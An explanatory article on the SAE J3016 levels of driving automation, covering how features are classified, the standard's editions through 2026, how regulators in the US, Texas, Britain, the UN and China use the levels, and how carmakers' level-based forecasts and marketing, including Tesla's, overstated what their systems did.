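# The SAE levels of driving automation as a measure of self-driving progress

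## What the six levels mean and how a feature is classified

The document SAE J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, by how driving is divided between a person and a machine. The person does all of the driving at Level 0, while at Level 5 the machine does all of it, on any road and in any weather that a typical human driver could handle. The numbers now appear in laws, company forecasts and advertising. The publisher, SAE International, is an association of more than 128,000 engineers and technical specialists from the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. Volunteers write its standards, and no one is required to use them. Its On-Road Automated Driving committee is responsible for J3016 and wrote the 2021 edition jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

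SAE International published the first edition of J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving*, in January 2014, largely to address confusion over terms. "Self-driving" could mean a car with nobody at the wheel or one that did a small part of the driving. Two government agencies had each published a scheme of levels in 2013, and the schemes did not match. According to OEM Off-Highway's *Automated Driving*, SAE wanted one vocabulary that engineers, lawyers, journalists and the public could share. In an interview in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), committee chair Barbara Wendling called J3016 "a convention" that "could be other than it is", but defended it as comprehensive and coherent.

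### The vocabulary

The levels depend on a few terms, defined here as in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A later edition reworded the short descriptions of the levels, and the end of this section covers that change.

The dynamic driving task (DDT) consists of the "real-time operational and tactical functions required to operate a vehicle" in traffic. SAE lists six subtasks:

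1. steering
2. speeding up and slowing down
3. watching the surroundings, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response
4. carrying out that response
5. planning manoeuvres
6. making the car noticeable to others with lights, horn, signals or gestures

The task does not include deciding whether, when and where to travel. Items 3 and 4 together are called object and event detection and response, and much of the scale depends on whether the driver or the system performs them.

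The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions the maker designed a feature for, such as road type, area, speed, weather and time of day. Each feature has exactly one ODD, however many conditions it includes. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, always by the same route.

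Fallback is the response when something fails or the car leaves its ODD. A human can either keep driving or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which SAE defines as "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. An automated system can do only the latter. Depending on the failure, it may stop in its lane or, like the driverless city vehicle in one of SAE's examples, turn on the hazard lights, pull over to the shoulder, park and call for help.

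The fallback-ready user exists only at Level 3. This user need not watch the road but must be qualified and able to drive, and must be "receptive" to a request from the system to take over and to an obvious breakdown of the car. SAE explains the difference between receptive and watchful with the example of a telephone, which people notice ringing without having monitored it. A fallback-ready user should feel a burst tyre dragging the car to the left, but is not expected to notice that the glass has dropped out of a side mirror. The system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after requesting a takeover.

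### The questions

To classify a feature, one asks the following in order and stops at the first answer that settles the level.

1. Is the control sustained? SAE means by this that the feature works "both between and across external events": it responds to other cars, lane markings and signs, and it carries on when there is nothing to respond to. Conventional cruise control, which holds a speed whatever the traffic does, fails here. So does anything that acts for a moment and then drops out. If the answer is no, the feature is not driving automation.
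2. Does it control steering, speed or both? If only one of the two, it is Level 1.
3. Does it perform the whole driving task, including watching the road and responding to everything that matters there? If it handles steering and speed but leaves the rest to the driver, it is Level 2.
4. Who provides the fallback? If the system sometimes needs a human for it, Level 3.
5. Is the ODD limited? If yes, Level 4. If no, Level 5.

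| Level | Name (2021 edition) | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | ODD | Person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited | Driver, supervising |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited | Driver, supervising |
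| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited | Fallback-ready user |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited | Passenger |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited | Passenger |

SAE calls Level 1 and 2 features driver support features and reserves the term automated driving system (ADS) for Levels 3 to 5. Wendling described the boundary between the two groups as "a very bright line". The scheme has no Level 2-plus, although suppliers use the term in their brochures. It also has no Level 2.5, because a fraction would blur who is supposed to do what.

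A Level 5 system must be able to drive wherever a typically skilled human reasonably could within its region of the world, so "unlimited" still allows some exceptions. The system may pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm or a flooded road. It may also operate only in the United States for legal or business reasons and remain Level 5, provided the restriction isn't due to a limit of the technology.

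### Four features

Automatic emergency braking is excluded at the first question because it intervenes only briefly, when a collision threatens, and so never takes over any part of the driving task. SAE puts it outside the taxonomy, along with stability control, lane keeping assistance and hazard warnings, and describes such momentary systems as "not classifiable (other than at Level 0)". The words in brackets have caused some confusion. In its chart for the general public, SAE International (2021) lists warnings and momentary assistance under Level 0, and SAE International's *Driver-Vehicle Interface Considerations for Lane Keeping Assistance Systems* (2024) labels lane keeping assistance "SAE Level 0". These statements are consistent if Level 0 means that the driver is still doing all the driving.

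Specialists also get this wrong. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how drivers, carmakers and policymakers use the scale, places lane keeping assistance at Level 1 and describes it as help with keeping the car centred. Continuous centring is Level 1, but SAE uses the name lane keeping assistance for a brief correction when the car drifts out of its lane.

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car ahead, is Level 1 on its own, and so is lane centring. Together they are Level 2. Under the third question, they cannot be classed any higher, because the system can detect the lane lines and the car in front but cannot recognise or respond to some other events, which the driver has to cover. Hands-free driving does not change the level. General Motors designed Super Cruise for hands-free use, with a camera that checks whether the driver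 is paying attention, but Wendling classed it as Level 2, along with Tesla's Autopilot, because the driver must be ready to take over "with or without notice at any time".

Suppose a traffic-jam system works only in dense motorway traffic and lets the driver read a book. Within that domain it performs the whole driving task, so the person behind the wheel is no longer driving. It differs in kind from a system the driver must supervise, even if the two look the same from the outside. When it meets a crash scene it cannot get around, it issues a request to intervene, and the person has to put the book down and drive. The system is Level 3 because it relies on that person to respond. It stays at Level 3 even if it can often pull over by itself, because a system that cannot guarantee a minimal risk condition everywhere in its operational design domain (ODD) still needs a human ready to take over.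 Wendling gives the example of a failure on a bridge with no shoulder.

Many cars also stop in their lane if the human ignores the request. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as fallback, so it does not make the feature Level 4.

A robotaxi that serves a single city, with no one at the wheel and no need for anyone to take over, is Level 4 because it passes the first four questions but not the fifth. SAE considers it incorrect to call such a vehicle "fully automated", because someone who cannot drive could not use it to go everywhere a driver can. The same taxi would be Level 3 if its operator relied on a remote employee to perform the fallback, even occasionally.

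A maker can define the ODD as narrowly as it likes, so a high-level feature is not necessarily hard to build. SAE points out that driverless people movers and airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is technically much harder to build. The level and the ODD are separate dimensions, and SAE acknowledges that it combined them into one set of numbers for simplicity. SAE advises giving both when describing a feature, but in practice people quote the level and leave out the ODD, which readers need to judge how much the feature can do.

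### Assigned, not measured

The SAE levels classify driving automation features rather than whole cars. A car may have several features, and its level at any moment is "determined by the feature(s) that are engaged". SAE describes a vehicle with Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 automated valet parking, which its owner can also drive at Level 0 with all of them off. The exception is a vehicle designed to run only under automation, such as a robotaxi without pedals, where the feature and the vehicle have the same level. Instead of "Level 3 car", the recommended phrase is "Level 3 ADS-equipped vehicle".

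Under clause 8.2 of the 2021 edition, headed "Levels are Assigned, Rather than Measured", a feature's level depends on the manufacturer's design intent. The committee considers it "not possible to describe or specify a complete test" that would establish the level. Even the flow chart for classifying features comes with a warning that the information needed to answer its questions "cannot be empirically derived", so anyone using it has to ask the manufacturer or read the manual.

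A feature's design determines the user's role, regardless of how the user behaves. SAE says that a driver who switches on Level 1 adaptive cruise control and stops looking at the road "still has the role of driver, even while s/he is neglecting it", although it would be natural to say that the car is driving itself. Similarly, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user, but is doing the job badly. This part of the rule is easy to defend, because if misuse could change the level, a reckless driver could raise the level of cruise control by not paying attention.

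The rule is harder to accept for a prototype robotaxi that is designed for Level 4 but tested on a public road with a safety driver who watches constantly and takes the wheel when needed. It looks like Level 2 to an onlooker, but its level depends on the product the company intends to release. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) states that it is "incorrect to classify a Level 4 design-intended ADS feature" as Level 2 "simply because on-road testing requires a test driver", and the 2021 edition kept the passage.

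A prototype is classified by the level its makers designed it for, even while a safety driver supervises it, because the safety driver is part of the test and will not be part of the product. Otherwise, every driverless system would be at Level 2 until it first carried a passenger without a safety driver. But this means that a prototype whose safety driver has to intervene every few minutes and a taxi that runs all day with an empty front seat are both Level 4, if that is what their makers designed them to be. Failures do not lower a feature's level, so one designed for Level 5 does not drop to Level 4 "simply by virtue of encountering a particular road" that it cannot handle.

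Makers can't choose any level they like, though. SAE derives the roles from the design together with "the instructions provided to the user", so a feature sold with a manual that tells drivers to keep watching the road is a driver support feature. Wendling said a company cannot claim that its system performs the complete task "except sometimes it screws up", expect the customer to watch for those failures, and still call it an ADS. An outsider can also object that a supposed Level 4 feature depends on a human for fallback and so fails the definition. These objections all concern what the human and the system are each supposed to do, rather than how well the car drives, and J3016 gives no way to turn a record of good or bad driving into a level.

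The public is not entirely to blame for reading the numbers as a measure of ability, because SAE's definitions encourage that reading. SAE defines an ADS as hardware and software "collectively capable of performing the entire DDT", and it describes the entries in its summary table as minimum capabilities for each level. A reader who misses clause 8.2 will reasonably conclude that somebody has verified those capabilities. In *SAE refines AD and ADAS level definitions*, Butcher (2021) introduced the 2021 edition to the trade as "the industry's reference for driving automation capabilities".

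### The editions from 2014 to 2026

The levels are older than J3016. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published a set in July 2013, two months after the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published its own. SAE's task force largely adopted the German scheme and added a level for full automation, which the Germans had not described. It did not adopt the American scheme because, the committee later explained, NHTSA had applied its levels to vehicles instead of to driving automation and had included momentary aids such as anti-lock brakes.

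The 2014 edition was an information report that defined only the top three levels in detail. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) kept the names, numbers and basic distinctions, clarified the boundaries between Levels 0, 1 and 2, and largely replaced the vague term "driving mode" with the operational design domain. The 2016 edition already contained the rule that levels are "assigned, rather than measured".

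In June 2018 the committee expanded the discussion at the back of the document to address what it called "frequently misunderstood concepts". It added the clause on test vehicles and a statement that the levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they name categories and don't rank them by "relative merit, technology sophistication, or order of deployment". The committee added this statement four years after the first version, which suggests that people were already treating the levels as a ranking. The 2018 text also introduced "driver support feature" as a name for Levels 1 and 2, and it narrowed the definition of fallback to require an automated system to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. The 2016 wording had also allowed the system to drive on.

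The April 2021 edition, the first developed with ISO, removed much of the American jargon and clarified the line between Levels 3 and 4. It also defined remote driving and remote assistance, and allowed the fallback-ready user of a Level 3 vehicle to be in a different location from the vehicle. A tenth-anniversary report from SAE, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), describes a similar shift from shared technical terms to a growing concern with the roles of humans.

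The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) is dated 20 September 2026 and has 52 pages, eleven more than its predecessor, according to the standards seller Nimonik. The visible change is in the short descriptions of the levels, which no longer use "partial", "conditional", "high" and "full", adjectives that read very much like grades. Level 2 is now "Driver support for steering AND speed", and the driver has to supervise throughout and step in where necessary. Level 1 has the same wording with "OR" instead of "AND". At Level 3 the system drives within defined conditions, and a human must take over after "an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". At Level 4 the conditions are still defined, but human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk". Level 5 covers "all conditions in which humans can drive".

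It is less certain whether the definitions changed along with the descriptions. According to a note in Nimonik's listing, the new phrases are "NOT the definitions", which are in sections 4 and 5 of the document. The scope statement is otherwise close to the 2021 version. It keeps the rule about the engaged feature, the reference to the role each party is expected to play by design, and the example of the inattentive driver with Level 1 cruise control. Each new description also fits the 2021 definition of its level. The categories therefore seem to be the same under new labels, although the exact wording of the definitions may well have changed. The scope statement also has a new closing note that J3016 "is not a safety standard" and offers no guidance on how an automated system should drive safely.

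## How regulators took up the levels

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, numbered driving automation before SAE did. NHTSA's *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*, issued in May 2013, gave advice to states that were starting to allow tests of self-driving cars. At the time the agency knew of no prototype that could use public roads without someone in the driver's seat ready to take control. Its scale had five levels:

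- Level 0: The driver controls the brakes, steering and throttle at all times, though the car may give warnings.
- Level 1: The car automates one or more functions, which work independently of each other.
- Level 2: At least two main controls work together, so the driver can have hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals at once, but must keep watching the road.
- Level 3: The car does all the driving in some conditions, and the driver takes over occasionally, with comfortable warning.
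- Level 4: The car drives for the whole trip, with or without people in it.

NHTSA's Levels 2 and 3 closely resemble SAE's, but its Level 1 is much broader because it includes momentary aids such as automatic braking and electronic stability control, which SAE excludes. NHTSA had already required stability control on new light vehicles from model year 2011, so practically every new American car was at Level 1 or above on its scale. NHTSA's Level 4 covered SAE's top two levels. It would have included both a robotaxi confined to one city and a car that could drive anywhere, because NHTSA considered only whether anyone had to be available to drive during the trip.

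NHTSA also described its levels as segments of a "continuum" from no automation to full self-driving, so anyone who learned the numbers from this document learned them as a ranking. Five years later, SAE's committee added a statement that its levels are categories and not a ranking.

### From one scale to the other

The agency's parent, the U.S. Department of Transportation, dropped the 2013 scale in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, released in September 2016, and adopted SAE's definitions for consistency. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, the choice of scale had been "contested until now".

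The policy grouped the levels by whether the human (Levels 0 to 2) or the system (Levels 3 to 5) is mainly responsible for monitoring the road. It called vehicles in the upper group "highly automated" and asked companies to define the level and operational design domain (ODD) of each system in that group, as SAE recommends.

The policy's summary of the levels, however, changed their emphasis by describing every level above 0 in terms of what an automated system "can" do. At Level 2 it "can actually conduct some parts of the driving task", and at Level 5 it "can perform all driving tasks". A reader would have taken the number to show what the system was able to do, not what it was designed to do. NHTSA's later consumer chart, *Levels of Automation*, is closer to SAE's meaning, with captions such as "you drive, you monitor" for Levels 0 to 2 and "system drives, you ride" for Levels 4 and 5.

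Under the policy, each manufacturer was to classify its own system according to SAE's definitions. NHTSA would review the choice and "advise the manufacturer" if it disagreed. This guidance was voluntary. Binding federal safety standards still applied, but American manufacturers also certify their own compliance with those.

NHTSA later gave the categories legal consequences. It has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021, and NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current terms. The order defines each level as "coterminous" with the definition in the April 2021 edition of J3016. It applies when a Level 2 system or an automated driving system (ADS, meaning Levels 3 to 5) was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Level 1 systems are exempt. What a company must report depends on the category:

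| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, expected to exceed $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |

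NHTSA follows SAE in counting a prototype as an ADS if it is "intended to function" as one in its mature form, whether or not a safety driver is present. If a prototype robotaxi with an employee at the wheel scrapes a parked car and does $1,500 of damage, its developer therefore has to report the crash. A carmaker does not have to report the same crash by a customer supervising one of its Level 2 systems.

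The agency says the rule is stricter because of the higher level of automation and the use of driverless vehicles. But it relies on companies to report which category their systems belong to. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges that companies filing under earlier versions of the order sometimes classified Level 2 systems as ADS, or ADS as Level 2. NHTSA is working with them to correct the records. A company that deliberately chose the category with less paperwork would risk a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per day for an untruthful report.

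### A level in statute: Texas

The 2016 policy stated that NHTSA did not intend states to codify its guidance. Texas has since put the SAE levels into law through *S.B. No. 2807*, which the Texas Legislature passed in May 2025. Most of the act deals with driverless vehicles, but the sponsor's statement of intent, reproduced in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), concerns only trucking companies' fear that safety equipment might turn their independent contractors into employees.

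Texas defines Level 3, 4 and 5 automation by the criteria "specified in the SAE International Standard J3016 (April 2021)". It defines an automated driving system as one that can operate a vehicle at Level 3, 4 or 5, and an "automated motor vehicle" as one with a system capable of Level 4 or 5. Most of the new duties apply only to automated motor vehicles. Like the federal policy, Texas treats a level as something a vehicle is capable of.

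When an automated driving system is engaged, the system is legally the operator of the vehicle. For an automated motor vehicle, the police issue any traffic citation to the owner, or to the company if it holds a state authorization. No one in such a vehicle needs a driving licence while the system is engaged. The engaged system is also the operator at Level 3, but the provision on citations covers only automated motor vehicles, so it does not settle who should receive the ticket for a Level 3 vehicle.

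A company needs an authorization to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. Texas has enforced this since 28 May 2026, and each day of operating without one is a separate misdemeanour. Private owners using their own cars for personal trips are exempt. To apply, a company gives its contact details and each vehicle's identification number, year, make and model. Either the company or the manufacturer must also state that each vehicle:

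- is capable of obeying traffic law
- has a recording device
- has an automated driving system that complies with federal law
- can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails
- is registered and titled in Texas
- carries the required insurance

Finally, the company certifies that it has given the state's Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews. The plan covers how to reach the company's support staff, how to move and tow the vehicle safely, and how to tell whether the system is engaged.

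The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles reviews the application on paper, with no driving test, and must approve it if it is complete and meets these requirements. According to the department's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, there is no fee, and an authorization doesn't expire.

The replies to public comments in the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) show how little information the department can require from applicants. Dallas wanted applicants to submit their crash history, and Austin wanted companies to report major changes to the ODD. The department replied that the statute did not allow it to require either. Austin also wanted applicants to disclose their SAE level, partly so that police and fire crews would know what kind of vehicle they were dealing with. The department refused that too, as outside its rulemaking authority. The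 law therefore depends on a level that applicants don't have to state on the application form. The closest they come to declaring one is the statement about the minimal risk condition, since reaching that condition without human help separates Level 4 from Level 3.

Once it has issued an authorization, the department can act in two ways. If a company fails to keep its documents up to date, the department can suspend the authorization immediately, and must restore it when the papers arrive. Safety problems take longer. The department must first determine that a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and endangers the public, which means that its operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. It then follows these steps:

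1. It sends the company a notice with its evidence and a reasonable period to fix the problem.
2. If the company certifies that it has fixed the problem and explains how, the matter normally ends there.
3. If not, the department suspends, revokes, cancels or restricts the authorization for that vehicle. The company has ten days to request a review, and the sanction takes effect only when the decision is final.
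4. The company then has another ten days to request a hearing before a separate state office. If that office does not hold the hearing within 60 days of the final decision, the authorization comes back automatically.

Police in Texas can still issue tickets in the meantime, but cities cannot impose their own rules on these vehicles. Companies in effect certify themselves at the start, and the state must meet a fairly high threshold to intervene later. Texas previously required no such authorization, so the system at least gives the state a list of vehicles and a company to contact.

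#### What happens when SAE revises the text

SAE published a new edition of J3016 in September 2026, less than four months after Texas began enforcement. The Texas definitions did not change, because the statute refers to the April 2021 edition. Until the legislature amends the law, a company must use the 2021 text to determine whether its truck is an automated motor vehicle. NHTSA's crash-reporting order also refers to the 2021 edition and cites its section numbers.

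Texas has a good reason to tie its law to one dated edition. Operating without an authorization is a crime there, and if the law followed the latest edition, a committee of volunteer engineers could change the scope of that crime without a vote in the legislature. The drawback is that the law's definitions may come to differ from the ones engineers use. The difference is probably small for now, since the new edition mainly changes the short descriptions of the levels. But if SAE moves the boundary between Levels 3 and 4, an engineer could correctly call a system Level 3 while Texas treats it as Level 4.

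### Rules elsewhere

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use the SAE levels. A vehicle passes the act's self-driving test if its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. An SAE level is based on design intent, whereas the British test also requires ability, and the government must be satisfied of that ability before it authorises the vehicle. The act's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

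The act divides features by whether they need a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who may have to take over. This is close to the distinction between Levels 3 and 4, but the act states it in plain legal terms that do not depend on an outside document.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. News reports and the UN itself have described it as a rule for Level 3, but its technical requirements specify how the system must behave and don't use the level number. The system must monitor whether the driver is available, and if the driver ignores a request to take over, it must start bringing the car to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. An authority must approve the vehicle type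 before the manufacturer can sell it, so the manufacturer's own declaration isn't enough.

The global technical regulation that countries approved in Geneva in June 2026 is much broader, covering automated driving systems in general. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) lists duties for safety management, safety documentation, testing and monitoring vehicles after release, along with methods for auditing them. These duties concern how a company demonstrates safety, and they could apply to an automated driving system at any SAE level.

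China's new mandatory standard, by contrast, uses levels. According to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026), it covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, except automated parking, and takes effect on 1 July 2027. The levels come from a Chinese classification, GB/T 40429-2021, which *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) describes as "broadly paralleling" J3016. Level 2 has a separate mandatory standard that applies from 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

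In China the level only determines which rules apply. The ministry's announcement, carried in Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), separately requires the system to be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver. Manufacturers must run simulations, track tests and road tests during development, and a Level 3 system must also monitor whether the driver is able to take over.

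### Do levels belong in law?

The best argument for putting levels in law is that traffic law assigns many duties to the driver, and a police officer at the roadside needs to know who has those duties. The level describes who is supposed to be driving before anything goes wrong. At Level 2 that is the human, and at Level 4, within the ODD, it is the system. Even good crash data cannot be used to determine this, because careful and careless drivers have the same legal duties.

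A legislature that accepts that the machine is driving must still decide who is responsible for how it drives, and Texas and Britain have decided differently. If a privately owned Level 4 car runs a red light in Texas, the ticket goes to the owner, who may have been asleep in the back. Under the British act, the person in charge of an authorised car is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, and the company behind the system answers to the regulator. The Texas act mostly leaves compensation for an injured pedestrian to insurance and existing liability law.

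The regulated company picks its own category, but this is less of a problem when the front seat is empty. A company cannot credibly call such a taxi Level 2, because nobody is there to supervise it. It could call the taxi Level 3 if remote staff provide the fallback, and on a plain reading of the Texas definitions it would then need no authorization. But the provision that lets the vehicle run without a licensed human driver would no longer apply.

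The objection is much stronger when someone is at the wheel, because an observer cannot tell a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver from a Level 2 product with an attentive customer. The difference affects which crashes the company must report. NHTSA can challenge a label by examining the manual, the driver monitoring and the company's plans, but all of that evidence comes from the company.

The larger problem is that even when a taxi is honestly labeled Level 4, Texas may not know whether it drives well. The Chinese standard suggests that a regulator can fix this and still keep the levels, as long as it tests performance separately. NHTSA's regulatory agenda includes a plan to request public comment on objective, repeatable tests for automated driving systems.

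## Level claims in company forecasts and marketing

Carmakers announced products by SAE level long before Texas put the levels into law. The announcements usually paired a level with a year, which made the levels sound like stages a company would reach in order.

### Forecasts with a level and a year

On 16 August 2016, Ford announced that it intended to have a "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable" vehicle in commercial use in 2021 for ride-hailing or ride-sharing, in a press release reprinted by Electrek (2016). The vehicle would have no steering wheel or pedals and would operate "within geo-fenced areas", meaning inside a mapped boundary, according to *Looking Further*, a page on Ford's website. Ford planned to skip Level 3 and take a "full leap", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*.

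In 2020 Ford postponed the launch of its driverless service to 2022 because of the pandemic. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was developing the driving system, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. The service never opened. Ford now sells BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 feature, and has announced a Level 3 feature for 2028.

In January 2017, Audi and the chipmaker Nvidia promised "advanced AI cars on the road starting in 2020" (NVIDIA, 2017). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a keynote speech that the cars would have Level 4 autonomy (NDTV, 2017). Audi had no Level 4 car on sale in 2020, and private buyers still cannot get one.

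In March 2017, BMW's head of autonomous driving, Elmar Frickenstein, told a panel in Berlin that the company was on the way to delivering a car in 2021 with Level 3, 4 and 5 autonomy. The electric iX, which BMW launched in 2021, had Level 2 features. German customers got a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h in 2024, but BMW sells no car that drives itself on the road at Level 4 or 5.

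Audi made another, more modest promise when it unveiled the A8 saloon in July 2017. It said that a "traffic jam pilot", which would drive in slow motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, would go into production from 2018. Elsewhere, Audi described the system as the first in the world to offer Level 3. By September, Audi (2017) was telling readers of its Australian customer magazine that hands-free motoring at those speeds "is a reality".

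Audi never activated the feature for customers. In May 2020 the company said there was no legal framework for Level 3 and that it could not get such a function approved in a production car anywhere in the world, according to Autovista24's *Audi A8 will not feature level 3 autonomy* (2020). Electrek quoted Audi's development chief ruling it out for that generation of the A8. The following month, countries adopted UN Regulation 157, the rule for automated lane keeping, and its first version had the same 60 km/h limit as Audi's feature. Honda and Mercedes-Benz then brought Level 3 features to market in 2021 and 2022, while Audi appears to have sold none since.

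Audi's forecast was wrong, but that is weak evidence of how well the system drove. Audi blamed the lack of approval rules, although it also had an obvious reason to prefer a legal explanation to a technical one.

### Scoring "Level 4 by 2020"

Ford's forecast is fairly easy to mark as a failure, because Ford said what the vehicle would do, where it would do it and that nobody would have a steering wheel. Even so, "high-volume" has no number attached. The bare phrase "Level 4 by 2020" is much harder to score, because it leaves out the operational design domain (ODD), the size of the fleet and whether a safety driver is on board. Depending on how one fills the gaps, it was either true already or badly wrong:

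| Possible meaning | True at the end of 2020? |
|---|---|
| Someone, somewhere, operates a Level 4 system | Yes: driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks had run for decades |
| A company tests prototypes designed for Level 4, with safety drivers | Yes: many companies did |
| The public can hail a taxi with nobody at the wheel in one area | Yes: Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, opened such a service in suburbs of Phoenix that October |
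| A private customer can buy a Level 4 car for public roads | No |
| Thousands of driverless taxis serve many cities | No |

The second row follows from the rule that a prototype's level depends on what it is designed to do. A company could therefore keep a promise of "Level 4 cars on the road" with one prototype and an employee supervising it. It could also narrow the ODD enough to meet the deadline.

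Reporters supplied their own broad definitions of Level 4. Reporting on the Nvidia announcement, Burgess (2017), in *Audi and Nvidia to introduce AI car by 2020*, explained it as "full autonomy outside extreme scenarios", and NDTV said the AI would be in control in all but "the most dire conditions". J3016 does not require a Level 4 vehicle to operate in such a wide range of conditions, as the airport shuttles show. Readers of these reports would have thought that a Level 4 car could go nearly everywhere, and that the level therefore measured how close the industry was to full automation.

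A forecast that anyone could check would say, for example, that by 31 December 2020 at least 100 Audis will carry paying passengers on the public streets of Munich, by day and night and in rain, with no one in the driver's seat and no remote employee who has to take over the driving. A company would have much more trouble claiming afterwards that this forecast had come true than claiming the same of "Level 4 by 2020".

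### Level 2+

When Ford gave up on Argo AI, it said it would move the money to "L2+/L3" technology. Suppliers had been using the unofficial term Level 2+ for years. Two years after its Level 4 announcement with Audi, Nvidia advertised a "Level 2+" system that combined cameras around the car with a camera watching the driver, and could handle motorway merges and lane changes. Some companies now use "Level 2++" for features that follow a navigation route through city streets, and Chinese brands have advertised "L2.9".

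All of these labels are meant to convey that a feature does more than keep the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Buyers need some way to tell Level 2 systems apart, because the level includes both basic motorway assistants that can't handle sharp bends and systems that can drive across a city and make the turns.

The plus sign adds a claim about the car's ability to a number that indicates who is responsible. The driver of a "Level 2.9" car has exactly the same duty as the driver of a Level 2 car, although the label suggests that only a tenth of the job is left. Supervision may even be harder in the more capable car, since people find it difficult to stay alert when almost nothing goes wrong. Stating the level together with the ODD, as SAE advises, would give the buyer the same information without the fraction.

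### Tesla's names and its answers to regulators

Tesla introduced the name Autopilot in 2014 and began selling an option called Full Self-Driving in October 2016. That month its chief executive, Elon Musk, said all new Teslas had the hardware needed for Level 5. In July 2020 Musk told a conference in Shanghai that Tesla would complete "the basic functionality for level five autonomy" that year. This forecast is also hard to score, because a car that attempts every part of a journey under supervision might have the "basic functionality" without being Level 5.

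Tesla gave a test version of Full Self-Driving to a small group of employees and customers in October 2020. Its main new feature was City Streets, which steers the car through turns and junctions. In December, Tesla lawyer Eric Williams wrote to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the company expected City Streets to "remain largely unchanged in a future, full release", Electrek reported. He also wrote that the finished feature would still be Level 2.

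A month later, on an earnings call, Musk said he was "highly confident the car will be able to drive itself" more reliably than a human within the year, according to Claims Journal (2021). DMV officials asked Tesla about this in a call on 9 March 2021. Their memo of the call, which the legal advocacy group PlainSite obtained and published, says "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ", referring to CJ Moore, a director of Autopilot software. It continues, "Tesla is at Level 2 currently." According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021), Tesla told the officials that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement and that it could not say whether the cars would reach Level 5 by the end of the year at that rate. CarScoops quoted a later DMV letter that recorded Tesla's position on City Streets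 and began "Notwithstanding other public messaging from Tesla".

Musk and Moore could both have been sincere, because Moore was classifying Tesla's existing feature and Musk was predicting one that it might have by December. But customers were paying for the existing feature under a name that described the predicted one. The predictions also turned out to be wrong. Tesla's consumer product, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is still Level 2 in late 2026.

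In November 2023 the California DMV filed accusations against Tesla over the two product names and an advertising claim, used since May 2021, that the system was designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". A judge heard the case in July 2025. On 16 December 2025 the department adopted the judge's finding that Tesla's use of the names was misleading and broke state law (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

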